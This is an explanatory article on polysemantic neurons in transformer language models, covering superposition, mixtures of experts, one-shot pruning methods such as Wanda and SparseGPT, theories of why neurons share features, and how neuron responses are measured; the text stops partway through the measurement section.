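# Polysemantic neurons in transformers and their division into input-specific experts

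## Neurons, experts and sparse weights in a transformer

A transformer is the type of neural network behind ChatGPT, Claude and most other current language models. It cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words), turns each token into a long list of numbers, and changes that list layer by layer until the last layer produces a probability for every possible next token. Neurons are the smallest parts of the network that researchers can examine separately, and each one computes a single number from its inputs. Researchers have often found that a neuron is polysemantic, meaning that it responds to several unrelated things. Bereska and Gavves (2024), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety*, give the example of a neuron that becomes active both for images of cats and for images of cars. Polysemantic neurons make a network harder to interpret. They may also make it harder to shrink,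 since a neuron that serves several purposes might need more of its weights (the numbers that training adjusts).

### The feed-forward block

Each layer of a transformer has an attention block, which moves information between tokens, and a feed-forward block, or MLP, which then processes each token separately. Both add their results to a running vector for each token, called the residual stream. *The Sparsity Whisperer* (Kong, Subramanian and colleagues, 2026) reports that the feed-forward blocks hold about two thirds of the weights in Llama 2 7B, an open model from Meta.

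The block comes in two common forms. The older one has two matrices with a curve between them:

$$\text{FFN}(x) = W_{\text{down}}\,\text{GELU}(W_{\text{up}}\,x)$$

The up matrix maps the token's vector $x$ to a longer vector. GELU then replaces each entry $z$ with $\text{GELU}(z) = z\,\Phi(z)$, where $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below $z$. Large positive entries stay almost unchanged, and large negative ones become close to zero. The down matrix maps the result back to the original length.

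Shazeer (2020), in *GLU Variants Improve Transformer*, tested versions with a gate, of which this one, SwiGLU, became the most popular:

$$\text{FFN}(x) = W_{\text{down}}\big(\text{SiLU}(W_{\text{gate}}\,x) \odot W_{\text{up}}\,x\big)$$

Here $\text{SiLU}(z) = z/(1+e^{-z})$, a curve much like GELU, and $\odot$ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. Three matrices need more parameters and computation than two of the same size, so Shazeer cut the length of the middle vector from 3,072 to 2,048 to keep the comparison fair. The gated versions still predicted text better. He had no explanation for this and credited "divine benevolence". *The Devil is in the Condition Numbers* (2026) lists Llama 3, DeepSeek-V2, Qwen 3 and Kimi K2 among the models that use SwiGLU. The three matrices are usually called the gate, up and down projections, and *Dependency-Aware Semi-Structured Sparsity of GLU Variants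 in Large Language Models* (2024) assigns these names in the same way.

Authors define "neuron" differently, which matters when comparing results. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) uses the word only for a value after the nonlinearity. *Wasserstein Distances, Neuronal Entanglement, and Sparsity* (Sawmya, Kong and colleagues, 2024) uses it for a row of any weight matrix in the block and examines the row's output before the nonlinearity. In what follows, a neuron is one row of a weight matrix together with the number it computes from each input. In the GELU form, neuron $i$ is row $i$ of the up matrix. Its dot product with $x$ passes through GELU, and the result scales column $i$ of the down matrix. In the gated form, position $i$ has two neurons, a gate row and an up row, and the block passes on only the product of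 their outputs, so a finding about gate neurons may not hold for that product.

Rows of the down matrix are also neurons under this definition, but they are less likely to be individually meaningful. Their outputs go straight into the residual stream, and rotating the stream's coordinates would not change the network's behavior if the surrounding matrices were adjusted to match. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) typically reserves the word "neuron" for coordinates that the architecture singles out, for example by applying a function like GELU to each entry separately, and calls such coordinates a privileged basis.

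### One neuron, two meanings

Take an input with three coordinates. The first is 1 if the token is a determiner (a word like "the"), the second is 1 if it is a closing bracket in computer code, and the third is 1 if the token is French. Neuron A has weights (3, 3, 0) and neuron B has weights (0, 3, 3). Before the nonlinearity they give:

| Token | Input | Neuron A | Neuron B |
|---|---|---|---|
| the | (1, 0, 0) | 3 | 0 |
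| } | (0, 1, 0) | 3 | 3 |
| maison | (0, 0, 1) | 0 | 3 |
| le | (1, 0, 1) | 3 | 3 |

Neuron A outputs 3 for both "the" and the bracket. GELU turns this into 2.996, so downstream components cannot distinguish the two from neuron A alone.

A feature is a property of the input that the network represents and uses, such as "this token is a determiner". A polysemantic neuron responds to several unrelated features, while a monosemantic neuron responds to only one. In superposition, a network represents more features than it has neurons or dimensions by using directions that overlap.

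The table also shows superposition, since two neurons represent three features. The feature directions are (3, 0) for determiners, (3, 3) for brackets and (0, 3) for French. Together, the two neurons distinguish "the" from a bracket. But "le" is both French and a determiner, and those two directions add up to (3, 3), so the neurons can't distinguish it from a bracket. This error is called interference. If French determiners are rare in the text, the error seldom occurs, which is roughly why superposition can be useful.

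All three definitions are looser than they look. Elhage and colleagues considered defining a feature as any function of the input, or as any property that humans can understand, and settled provisionally on a property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably devote a neuron. They admit that this is slightly circular. For polysemanticity, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of interpretability research, set a stricter test than a high output: changing the neuron's activation must also change the model's behaviour on both concepts. Sawmya and colleagues go the other way and treat every neuron as polysemantic to some degree, which makes the word useless for sorting neurons in their work. And superposition in large language models is still a hypothesis, as Barez and colleagues stress. Polysemantic neurons are what it predicts, but they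 can arise without it. (Neuron A would be just as polysemantic if the layer had a hundred neurons to spare.)

### Experts, and three things called sparse

A mixture of experts replaces a layer's single feed-forward block with several blocks, called experts, each with its own weights. A router, usually a small matrix trained with the rest of the model, scores the experts for each token. Only the few experts with the highest scores run, and the layer sums their outputs, weighted by their scores. DeepSeek-V3 uses this design.

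A mixture-of-experts model can be measured by its total weights or by the weights active for each token. Suppose a layer has 16 experts of 10 million weights each and the router picks two per token. The layer has to keep all 160 million weights in memory, but it computes with only 20 million for any one token. A comparison with an ordinary model can hold either the total or the active weights equal, and this choice can determine the result. With equal active weights, the mixture has far more neurons in total across which to spread its features.

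A router can be built by clustering a layer's inputs rather than by training. Sparse Expansion, a method by Sawmya and colleagues, does this and gives each cluster its own pruned copy of the layer.

People call all of this "sparse", along with two other things that have little to do with it. Weight sparsity is the share of weights that are zero, and the zeros sit in the same places whatever the input. Activation sparsity means that few neurons are active on a given input, and which ones they are changes from token to token. Routing sparsity means that few experts run. A model without a single zero weight can leave most of its neurons near zero on any given token, and a mixture of experts can consist entirely of dense experts. Neuron A has one zero among its three weights whether the token is "the" or "maison", but it is active only for the first of these. (Elhage and colleagues also call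 a feature sparse if it seldom occurs, which is a fact about the data and not about the weights.)

### Pruning in one shot

Pruning sets weights of a trained model to zero. One-shot pruning does this without retraining. It uses calibration data, a small sample of text run through the model to record which vectors reach each layer. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *A Simple and Effective Pruning Approach for Large Language Models*, use 128 sequences, as do Kong and colleagues. The methods set the lowest-scoring weights to zero and differ mainly in how they score a weight $W_{ij}$, which connects input channel $j$ to neuron $i$.

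The usual measure of the damage is perplexity. The model reads a held-out text of $N$ tokens, and one takes the probability it gave to each token that actually came next:

$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\Big(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log P(t_i \mid t_1,\dots,t_{i-1})\Big)$$

Lower perplexity is better. A perplexity of 5 means the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among five equally likely tokens.

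Magnitude pruning scores each weight by $|W_{ij}|$ and needs no calibration data. It works on many smaller networks but fails badly on large language models. In *SparseGPT*, Frantar and Alistarh (2023) found that under magnitude pruning, OPT-175B, an open model with 175 billion parameters, kept its accuracy only up to 10% sparsity, and its accuracy collapsed beyond 30%.

The score ignores how large the inputs are. Sun and colleagues correct for that with a method they call Wanda:

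$$S_{ij} = |W_{ij}| \cdot \lVert X_j \rVert_2$$

where $X_j$ collects the values of channel $j$ over all calibration tokens. Suppose a neuron has weights 0.5 and 2, on channels with norms 100 and 1. Magnitude pruning deletes the 0.5. Wanda scores the two weights at 50 and 2 and deletes the other one, which does much less harm to the output. The numbers are not far-fetched, because large language models have a few channels about 100 times larger than the rest. Wanda also ranks weights within each neuron, so that every neuron loses the same share. On LLaMA-7B with half the weights gone, this gave a perplexity of 7.26, against 7.95 for the same score ranked across the whole layer. It also means that a neuron which needs more weights than its neighbours cannot keep more.

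SparseGPT goes further and adjusts the weights that survive. For each layer it looks for a sparse matrix whose outputs on the calibration inputs $X$ stay as close as possible, in squared error, to the original outputs $WX$. The inputs enter through the matrix $H = XX^\top$, which records how strongly each pair of channels varies together. Deleting weight $w_m$ from a neuron costs an error $\varepsilon_m$, provided that the neuron's other weights shift by $\delta$:

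$$\varepsilon_m = \frac{w_m^2}{[H^{-1}]_{mm}}, \qquad \delta = -\frac{w_m}{[H^{-1}]_{mm}}\,H^{-1}_{:,m}$$

Shifting the surviving weights can reduce the error from pruning. Suppose two channels each have norm 1 and their inner product is 0.9, so they rise and fall nearly together. Deleting a weight of 1 from one channel and leaving the other weight alone gives a squared error of 1. SparseGPT adds 0.9 to the surviving weight to compensate, which reduces the error to 0.19. If the channels are orthogonal, the surviving weight can't compensate for the deleted one, and Sun and colleagues show that the SparseGPT score then reduces to the square of Wanda's.

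Doing this exactly would require a separate matrix inversion for every neuron. Frantar and Alistarh avoid that by processing the columns in a fixed order, using the same sequence of inverses for all rows, and adjusting only weights in columns not yet processed. This makes the compensation slightly weaker, but the method can prune a 175-billion-parameter model in under four and a half hours.

Unstructured sparsity lets the zeros fall anywhere. The 2:4 pattern requires two zeros in every group of four consecutive weights, an arrangement that lets NVIDIA's graphics processors skip the zeros. Sun and colleagues measured a speedup of about 1.6 times on LLaMA-65B's matrix multiplications and an end-to-end speedup of 1.24 times on LLaMA-7B. Both 2:4 and 50% unstructured sparsity remove half the weights, but 2:4 allows only 6 of the 16 possible patterns in each group of four. A neuron with three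 important weights in the same group must therefore lose one.

Kong and colleagues ran all three methods on the same models. These are perplexities on WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles:

| Model and method | No pruning | 50% unstructured | 2:4 | 65% unstructured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, magnitude | 5.12 | 14.89 | 54.39 | 37,000 |
| Llama 2 7B, Wanda | 5.12 | 6.31 | 10.53 | 18.81 |
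| Llama 2 7B, SparseGPT | 5.12 | 6.09 | 8.18 | 10.64 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, magnitude | 5.84 | 150.9 | 765.3 | 34,000 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Wanda | 5.84 | 8.76 | 18.87 | 36.48 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, SparseGPT | 5.84 | 7.80 | 11.19 | 14.51 |

Removing half the weights raises perplexity moderately, and removing more raises it steeply. The increase is smaller for larger models. At 50% sparsity, SparseGPT raises the perplexity of Llama 2 70B from 3.12 to only 3.81.

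Small differences in such tables may not be reliable. Sun and colleagues found the opposite order on Llama 2 7B at 50% sparsity, with a perplexity of 6.42 for Wanda and 6.51 for SparseGPT. They calibrated on general web text, while Kong and colleagues calibrated on the training part of WikiText-2, which probably favours SparseGPT because it fits its weights to the calibration data. Perplexity can also understate the damage. As it rose from 5.12 to 6.09, the average score on six benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning fell from 53.2 to 48.4. One-shot results, however, overstate how much sparsity has to harm a model. Sun and colleagues retrained a half-pruned LLaMA-7B for three days on four processors, keeping the pruned weights at zero, and its perplexity fell from 7.26 to 5.98, close to the original 5.68.

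### Sparse autoencoders, and two questions

The best-known way to deal with polysemantic neurons is to train an auxiliary network, called a sparse autoencoder (SAE), on the activations of a finished model. The SAE approximates each activation vector $h$ as a combination of a few items from a large learned dictionary. An encoder computes $z = \sigma(W_{\text{in}}h + b)$, which has many more entries than $h$, and a decoder reconstructs $h$ from $z$. The training objective penalises both poor reconstruction and too many active entries in $z$. The dictionary items often correspond to recognisable features much better than neurons do. But the SAE doesn't change the model, which still computes with its original neurons.

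Splitting neurons and removing weights change the model itself, and neuron A suggests why someone might hope for more from this approach. If all program code goes to one expert and all prose to another, each expert gets a copy of the neuron. The code copy never receives a determiner, so its first weight can be removed, leaving (0, 3, 0). The prose copy can be reduced to (3, 0, 0). Each copy then has one meaning and fewer weights. But real neurons have thousands of inputs, and their features do not each correspond to a single input coordinate. Experiments are needed to show whether splitting a neuron by input makes it simpler in this sense or only easier to prune. It is also unclear whether sparsity makes a model more readable or only smaller, since a third of neuron A's weights were zero from the start and its output still did not distinguish "the" from a bracket.

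## Theory: why one neuron comes to serve several features

Whether splitting a neuron will simplify it depends on why it responds to several features. The network may have more features to represent than neurons. Two features may have been assigned to the same neuron by chance when training started. Or the features may lie along directions that don't line up with individual neurons. Most of the evidence comes from toy models, which are small networks where researchers choose the features and can inspect every weight.

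### Scarcity

The scarcity argument assumes that a network has more useful features to represent than it has neurons. Most features are rare, so they seldom interfere with each other, and a later nonlinearity can remove much of the interference that remains. Training therefore reaches a lower loss by representing the extra features than by leaving them out. Once a layer represents more features than it has neurons, at least one neuron must respond to two of them.

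Elhage and colleagues tested this with a network that compresses a list of features $x$ into a shorter vector $h$ and then tries to restore it. Each feature is zero with some fixed probability (its sparsity) and otherwise a random number between 0 and 1:

$$h = Wx, \qquad x' = \text{ReLU}(W^\top h + b)$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Column $W_i$ is the direction of feature $i$ in $h$. The loss is the squared error, weighted by each feature's importance. With five features, two dimensions and no sparsity, training kept the two most important features at right angles and dropped the other three. At 80% sparsity it kept four features, as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90% it kept all five, arranged as a pentagon. Without the ReLU, the network never kept more features than it had dimensions.

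The loss shows why the ReLU matters so much. If exactly one feature is active, with value 1, and the bias is zero, the loss is

$$\sum_i I_i\,(1-\lVert W_i\rVert^2)^2 \;+\; \sum_{i\neq j} I_j\,\text{ReLU}(W_j\cdot W_i)^2$$

where $I_i$ is the importance of feature $i$. The first sum falls as the network represents more features, and the second is the interference between them. Without the ReLU every overlap adds to the loss. With it, directions more than 90 degrees apart interfere at no cost, at least while only one feature is active at a time, and a negative bias makes small positive overlaps free as well.

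Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) analyze the smallest case in their survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*. Two features, each present with probability $p$, share one dimension $h$ with weights 1 and −1. The network reads the first feature as $\text{ReLU}(h)$ and the second as $\text{ReLU}(-h)$. This fails only when both are present, because they cancel and the network reads neither, so the expected squared error is $2p^2$. Keeping one feature and always predicting zero for the other gives an error of $p$. At $p = 0.1$, the error is 0.02 with sharing and 0.1 without. Sharing gives a lower error whenever $p$ is below one half, or below one third if the network predicts the dropped feature's average instead of zero. A linear readout does much worse, explaining at most half the variance of either feature, however rare they are.

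### How much of a dimension each feature gets

Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues (2022), in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, measure a feature's share of a layer by its capacity:

$$C_i = \frac{(W_i\cdot W_i)^2}{\sum_j (W_i\cdot W_j)^2}$$

The sum in the denominator includes feature $i$ itself. A feature at right angles to all others has capacity 1, and overlap with other features lowers that capacity. The capacities of the features in a layer cannot add up to more than the layer's number of dimensions.

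Three vectors of length 1 can be placed in a plane 120 degrees apart. Each has a dot product of 1 with itself and −1/2 with each of the other two, so its capacity is $1/(1 + \tfrac14 + \tfrac14) = 2/3$. The three capacities add up to 2, the full capacity of the plane. The earlier example with neurons A and B is less efficient. Its three directions, (3, 0), (3, 3) and (0, 3), have capacities of 1/2, 2/3 and 1/2, which add up to only 5/3.

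A network that uses all its capacity can still make errors. With the 120-degree arrangement and a ReLU readout, the network recovers any single active feature exactly. If two features of strength 1 are active, it reads each as 1/2. If all three are equally active, they cancel to zero, and no readout can distinguish this input from one with no active features.

The capacity formula also helps to explain which features share dimensions. If giving feature 1 a little more capacity would lower the loss more than giving it to feature 2, then moving capacity from 2 to 1 would lower the loss, so the network isn't at its optimum. At the optimum, giving a little more capacity to any of the features that share dimensions must therefore lower the loss by the same amount. A feature keeps a full dimension if more capacity would still lower the loss by more than this amount, and it gets no capacity if even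 the first bit would lower the loss by less. For this argument, Scherlis and colleagues assume only that more capacity never hurts and that each allocation within the limits is possible with some set of weights.

Whether any features end up sharing depends on the returns to capacity. If each additional bit is worth less than the last, spreading capacity over several features is best. If each is worth more than the last, the optimum is all or nothing. To see which case applies, Scherlis and colleagues solved a model exactly. Its target is $y = \sum_i v_i x_i^2$, where $v_i$ is the importance of feature $i$, and a network with fewer neurons than features approximates it by $\lVert Wx\rVert^2 + b$. The features are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1. Their kurtosis $k = \mathbb{E}[x_i^4]$ measures how much of the variance comes from rare, large values, and equals 3 for a normal distribution.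 For $k > 3$ the best allocation is

$$C_i = \frac{k-1}{k-3}\cdot\frac{v_i}{\lambda} - \frac{2}{k-3}$$

cut off below at 0 and above at 1. The number $\lambda$ takes whatever value makes the capacities add up to the number of neurons. For $k \le 3$ nothing is shared, and the most important features get one dimension each.

Sparse features have high kurtosis. A feature that is zero on most inputs, and $+a$ or $-a$ on a share $p$ of them, has a kurtosis of $1/p$. Here is what the formula gives for two neurons and four such features:

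| Each feature is active on | Importance 2 | Importance 0.7 | Importance 0.55 | Importance 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| half of all inputs | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| one input in 9 | 1 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0 |
| one input in 100 | 1 | 0.49 | 0.38 | 0.13 |

As the features become rarer, more of them fit into the second dimension, but in this model the first still represents only the most important one. In a network with 20 features and 5 dimensions, Elhage and colleagues found that even the most important feature shared its dimensions with others at very high sparsity.

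How often a feature occurs also affects whether a network represents it. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025) trained toy models on 1,000 features of unequal frequency and found that the more frequent ones tended to have longer direction vectors. Most vectors had a length near 0 or near 1, meaning that the models had either dropped the feature or represented it. Weight decay, a common training penalty on large weights, changed how many features the models represented. The amount of superposition therefore depends on how the network is trained as well as on the data.

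### Accident

*What Causes Polysemanticity?* (Lecomte and colleagues, 2024) shows that features can share neurons even when a network has a neuron for every feature, so scarcity is not the only cause. A preliminary report of the same work, *Incidental polysemanticity*, explains the mechanism. It uses a network much like that of Elhage and colleagues, but with at least as many neurons $m$ as features $n$, exactly one feature active on each input, and a training penalty on the sum of absolute activations (an L1 penalty).

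At the start, every feature has a small random weight on every neuron. During training, the need to represent the feature makes each weight grow in proportion to its size, while the penalty shrinks all weights at the same constant rate. Weights above a threshold therefore grow, and those below it shrink. The threshold rises during training until each feature has only one neuron left, usually the one on which it happened to have the largest weight at the start.

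Nothing in this process stops two features from ending up on the same neuron, and any given pair will do so with probability $1/m$. If their weights have the same sign, the features interfere, and at least one loses the neuron. If the signs are opposite, one feature makes the neuron positive and the other makes it negative. The ReLU at the output then separates them without error, so training has no reason to move either. Half of the collisions are of this harmless kind. With about $n^2/2$ pairs, the expected number of polysemantic neurons is

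$$\frac{n^2}{2}\cdot\frac{1}{m}\cdot\frac{1}{2} = \frac{n^2}{4m}$$

This formula agreed well with results from networks trained on 256 features with between 256 and 4,096 neurons. It predicts 64 polysemantic neurons in a network of 256 neurons and 4 in a network of 4,096. Reducing the expected number to one would take 16,384 neurons, or 64 per feature.

It is unclear how much of this applies to language models. A reader of the report objected that the result probably depends on no two features occurring together. If two features with opposite signs are both present, they cancel, so separating them would lower the loss. The authors replied that most pairs of unrelated features co-occur very rarely, but agreed that someone should vary the rate of co-occurrence and measure the effect. They also concede that L1 penalties on activations are not very common in practice. Shi and colleagues note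 that noise can also preserve such collisions, so the penalty may not be essential.

Separate evidence suggests that a network's initial parameters matter. In *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models* (2022), networks initialized with negative biases, which make neurons harder to activate, became about as monosemantic as the best networks trained with an L1 penalty, and had a lower loss. So at least some polysemantic solutions are just where training happened to stop, and the network could have had more monosemantic neurons without a higher loss.

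If a neuron comes to serve several features by accident, a simple repair might work. *Incidental polysemanticity* proposes duplicating a neuron that serves two features, halving the outgoing weights so that the output stays the same, adding a little noise to each copy's incoming weights, and training a bit longer. The copies might then diverge until each serves one feature. The paper does not test this proposal, which is close to splitting neurons into experts. The main difference is that both copies still receive every input.

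### Choice of basis

A neuron can also respond to several features whose directions are orthogonal. Suppose a layer represents two features by the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1), one neuron each. Rotating both by 45 degrees gives (0.71, 0.71) and (−0.71, 0.71). Each neuron now responds to both features, but the two directions are still at right angles and each feature still has a capacity of 1. If the next matrix undoes the rotation, the network computes exactly what it did before. Finding that individual neurons respond to several features therefore does not prove superposition, which depends on the angles between feature directions, and rotation does not change those angles.

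*Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (Solinsky and Pakhomov, 2026) treats this as the basic reason for polysemanticity. In its example, a network represents "noun", "singular" and "animal" with one coordinate each. If these three vectors are replaced with (0.5, −3, 2), (1.5, 7, 4) and (6, −2.5, 1) and the surrounding matrices are adjusted to match, the network behaves as before, but every coordinate now mixes all three concepts. On this view, a coordinate with a clear meaning is surprising, because almost every choice of coordinates gives a mixture.

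The argument is convincing for the residual stream, which has no privileged basis. It is weaker inside a feed-forward block, where GELU or the product in SwiGLU acts on each entry separately, so a later matrix cannot simply undo a rotation applied beforehand. Solinsky and Pakhomov accept that such nonlinearities "somewhat" concentrate meaning in single neurons. Elhage and colleagues stress that the nonlinearities encourage this concentration but do not guarantee it.

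The toy models of scarcity explain how features come to share dimensions, but they don't explain how the shared dimensions line up with neurons either. In the compression network of Elhage and colleagues, no nonlinearity acts on $h$, and in the model of Scherlis and colleagues, rotating $W$ leaves $\lVert Wx\rVert^2$ unchanged.

### Nonnegativity, and whether sparsity is enough

Whittington, Dorrell and colleagues (2022), in *Disentanglement with Biological Constraints*, give a more definite account of when features line up with neurons. They prove that if activations cannot be negative and the network keeps its total activity low, the best representation has neurons that respond to one factor each. (A factor here is an independent source of variation in the data, and plays the role of a feature.)

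A nonnegative neuron can have lower average squared activity when it represents one factor than when it mixes two. If two independent factors $e_1$ and $e_2$ are uniformly distributed between −1 and 1, a neuron that computes $0.8e_1 - 0.6e_2$ can fall as low as −1.4, so it needs a bias of 1.4 to stay nonnegative. A neuron that computes just $e_1$ has the same variance but needs a bias of only 1. The average squared activity is 2.29 for the mixed neuron and 1.33 for the pure one, because mixing lowers the neuron's minimum value and so requires a larger bias.

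A second theorem covers networks that receive only mixtures of the factors. Whittington and colleagues have since corrected it, giving a counterexample to the original version. The corrected theorem explicitly assumes that the representation is linear in the factors and that the readout weights have a fixed size. It also assumes at least as many neurons as factors, so it does not apply to superposition.

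In experiments with six factors, small linear networks learned pure neurons only when constrained to have nonnegative activations, low activity and small weights. Removing any one of these constraints produced mixed neurons. In networks with five hidden layers and nonlinear data, only the later layers became pure.

Sparsity alone does not seem to be enough to make neurons specialise, although many people expect it to be because only a few neurons can be active at once. Whittington and colleagues report that sparsity constraints did not produce pure neurons in their networks, and they conclude that ReLU helps because it forbids negative values, not because it makes activations sparse. This is limited evidence, since they give the result one sentence in the main text and put the experiment in an appendix. But the accident mechanism points in the same direction, because the L1 penalty there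 leaves each feature with a single neuron but still lets several features share that neuron. Features that occur rarely are also called sparse, and this kind of sparsity makes sharing even more advantageous.

A well-chosen sparsity penalty did help in at least one setting, however. *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models* found that too weak an L1 penalty gave more polysemantic neurons and too strong a penalty hurt performance. Sparse activations can probably encourage one-feature neurons without ensuring them. This conclusion does not cover weight sparsity, which none of these experiments clearly isolates.

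Nonnegativity would also remove the harmless collisions described above, since those require one of the two features to make the shared neuron negative. Current transformers don't quite satisfy this condition. GELU and SiLU come close, with minimums of about −0.17 and −0.28. But in SwiGLU the up neuron has no nonlinearity, so the product of gate and up can take large values of either sign. That product could be positive for one feature and negative for an unrelated one. If nonnegativity is what makes neurons pure, the popularity of gated layers should have made interpretability harder.

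### The cost of computing with shared neurons

So far this section has covered only how neurons store features. Feed-forward blocks also compute new features from old ones, such as "this token is French and a determiner", which takes far more neurons. The results below come from Hänni and colleagues (2024) and from Adler and Shavit's *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition* (2024), as Shi and colleagues present them.

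If only a fixed number of features are active at once, a layer can store $d'$ yes-or-no features in a number of dimensions proportional to $\log d'$. Adler and Shavit ask what it takes to compute $d'$ such features, where each is the AND of two inputs. They consider an architecture that must be able to compute any ordered list of $d'$ ANDs, depending on how one sets its weights. There are $d'!$ orderings of a given list, and each needs its own setting of the weights, so the weights must hold on the order of $d'\log d'$ bits. With a fixed number of layers and a fixed number of bits per weight, a network of width $m$ has on the order of $m^2$ bits. Hence

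$$m \ge c\,\sqrt{d' \log d'}$$

for some constant $c$. The bound holds even if the network may err on a fixed share, below one half, of a specified set of inputs.

For a million ANDs, a simple count gives a lower bound of about 18.5 million bits. At 8 bits per weight, that is 2.3 million weights, or one square matrix of width 1,520. This width is far below the million neurons needed with one AND each, so sharing saves many neurons, but it is far above what storage requires. Adler and Shavit give a construction that nearly reaches the bound, with a width proportional to $\sqrt{d'}\log d'$. It computes every AND exactly, provided that at most two inputs are active, and one can stack such layers without the errors adding up. The required width grows steeply if more inputs can be active.

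They also read the bound as a limit on compression, because a network that must keep all its behaviour can lose only a limited number of bits. This limit would matter for pruning. Shi and colleagues reasonably object that the bound applies to an architecture that can perform any task in a large family. A trained network performs one particular task, and some tasks need far fewer weights.

Hänni and colleagues study a fixed task, computing the ANDs of all pairs of $d$ inputs at once. Each neuron connects to a random subset of the inputs and has a bias of −1, so it is active when at least two of its inputs are present. Averaging over all neurons connected to both members of a pair shows whether that pair is present. A neuron with 100 inputs is highly polysemantic, since it responds to 4,950 pairs, but the average is still accurate because other active pairs rarely share many of the same neurons.

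For a fixed number of active inputs and a maximum error $\varepsilon$, the required width is proportional to $\varepsilon^{-2}\log^8 d$ if each input has its own coordinate. If the inputs are themselves in superposition, it is proportional to $\varepsilon^{-2}\sqrt{d}$, apart from logarithmic factors. Adler and Shavit's lower bound does not apply here because the list of ANDs is fixed, so the weights need not encode which ANDs to compute. The second width can therefore be smaller than their bound, which grows as the square root of the number of ANDs and so is proportional to $d$ for the roughly $d^2/2$ pairs of inputs. Both results describe very large networks. For a million inputs, $\log_2^8 d$ is about 25 billion, so the first bound is of little use for layers of realistic size.

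Random networks can make ANDs readable in this way without any training, so being able to read an AND from a layer doesn't show that the model uses it.

Adler, Alistarh and Shavit (2025) looked for a more systematic structure in trained networks, which they call feature channel coding. A channel is a set of neurons that work together for one output. Inputs relevant to that output connect to these neurons with weights of matching sign, and the next layer uses the neurons' combined activation. Suppose the channel for "French and determiner" consists of neurons 1, 4 and 7, and the channel for "code and bracket" consists of neurons 1, 5 and 9. A bracket in code activates neuron 1 but not 4 or 7, so only a third of the first channel is active, which is too little to pass a threshold of one half. Neuron 1 is polysemantic even though each channel it belongs to has one meaning. Shi and colleagues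 report that Adler, Alistarh and Shavit identified such channels from the signs of the weights in two-layer networks trained on sparse formulas of pairwise ANDs.

Training does not always find such codes. Braun and colleagues (2025) trained a network with 50 neurons to apply a ReLU to each of 100 features. Its loss was lower than if it had served 50 features perfectly and dropped the rest, which they took as computation in superposition. According to Shi and colleagues, Bhagat and colleagues (2026) then showed that the set-up had mixed the features into the target, and that the advantage vanished without this mixing. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) trained on the unmixed target. With squared error, the network served only half the features. Changing only the loss, to the fourth power of the error, which weights large errors more heavily, led the network to serve all 100. Each feature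 then used 5 to 7 of the 50 neurons, and each neuron served 10 to 12 features. Moving one feature's activation pattern onto another feature's neurons changed the output to the second feature every time, which is good evidence that the network used this code.

### What more neurons would do

These explanations are compatible, because the same layer can be short of neurons, have some accidental collisions among its common features, and have other features at an angle to its axes. But the explanations predict different effects from adding neurons.

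If scarcity is the cause, adding neurons may not help until the network is much wider. Elhage and colleagues found that as long as features far outnumber dimensions, doubling the dimensions doubles the number of features the network learns, so each neuron stays about as polysemantic as before. The same happens in the four-feature example above. With features active on one input in nine, a third neuron gives the second feature its own dimension, but the fourth feature, previously dropped, now shares the remaining dimension with the third, with capacities of 0.11 and 0.89. Sharing ends only when the network runs out of features worth adding. For computed features, sharing might even increase with width, because Adler and Shavit's bound lets the number of such features grow almost with the square of the width, though training may not get near this limit.

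If features share neurons by accident, the sharing should decline steadily as the layer widens. Doubling the number of neurons halves the number of polysemantic ones and cuts their share of the layer to a quarter of what it was. If the cause is a rotated basis, widening the layer should not help, and the remedy would be to change the nonlinearity or the training penalty.

The predicted effect of splitting neurons by input also depends on the explanation. If neurons serve several features because neurons are scarce, experts should help when each one receives inputs with fewer features in them, which is the premise behind toy experiments with mixtures of experts. Splitting the inputs at random would not reduce the number of features each expert receives. If neurons come to serve several features by accident, copying a neuron and continuing to train might be enough, whatever inputs the copies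 receive. If the features are at an angle to the axes, a copy restricted to a narrow set of inputs may look simpler only because most of the features it responds to no longer occur in those inputs.

Nobody has yet established which cause dominates in large language models. *Incidental polysemanticity* leaves open whether the finished weights are enough to identify the cause or whether one must also know how training went. Comparing layers of different widths is probably the best available test, but it requires counting features as well as neurons. A wider layer that is just as polysemantic as a narrow one could have a rotated basis, or it could have used the extra room for new features.

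## Observation: what individual neurons respond to, and how this is measured

To find out what a neuron responds to, researchers usually run a lot of data through the network, rank the inputs by the neuron's activation, and look for what the top ten or twenty have in common. This method worked well on image models. Zhou and colleagues (2015) and Bau and colleagues (2017), both cited in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021), used it to find neurons that respond to particular objects in photographs. If the top images show both cats and cars, as with the neuron Bereska and Gavves describe, the neuron looks polysemantic.

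In a language model, the inputs are snippets of text, and each is ranked by the neuron's activation on one token. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of neuron 111 in layer 1 of the smallest model in Pythia, a family of open language models from the research group EleutherAI. In a ranking over 10 billion tokens of training text, 16 of the top 20 snippets have the neuron active on the letters "he" in German words that start with "Schönhe". It also responds to "factors" after "prime", to "International Coven" (presumably the start of "Covenant") and to many other unrelated phrases. Most of these never reach the top 20, so the top snippets alone would make the neuron look like a detector for a German word fragment.

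### The same neuron on different texts

The choice of texts can completely change what a neuron appears to respond to. Bolukbasi and colleagues studied BERT, an older Google model that turns a sentence into a vector of 768 numbers, and ranked sentences by the value of a single entry in that vector. For entry 221, the top questions from the website Quora were about the meaning of songs, the top sentences from Wikipedia began with a date, and the top sentences from novels described somebody taking an object out of a pocket, coat or briefcase.

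They then showed annotators sets of ten sentences without revealing whether these came from the top of a ranking or were random:

| Ten sentences from | Sets | Both annotators saw a pattern |
|---|---|---|
| the top of the ranking for a neuron | 25 | 80% |
| the top of the ranking for a random direction | 33 | 82% |
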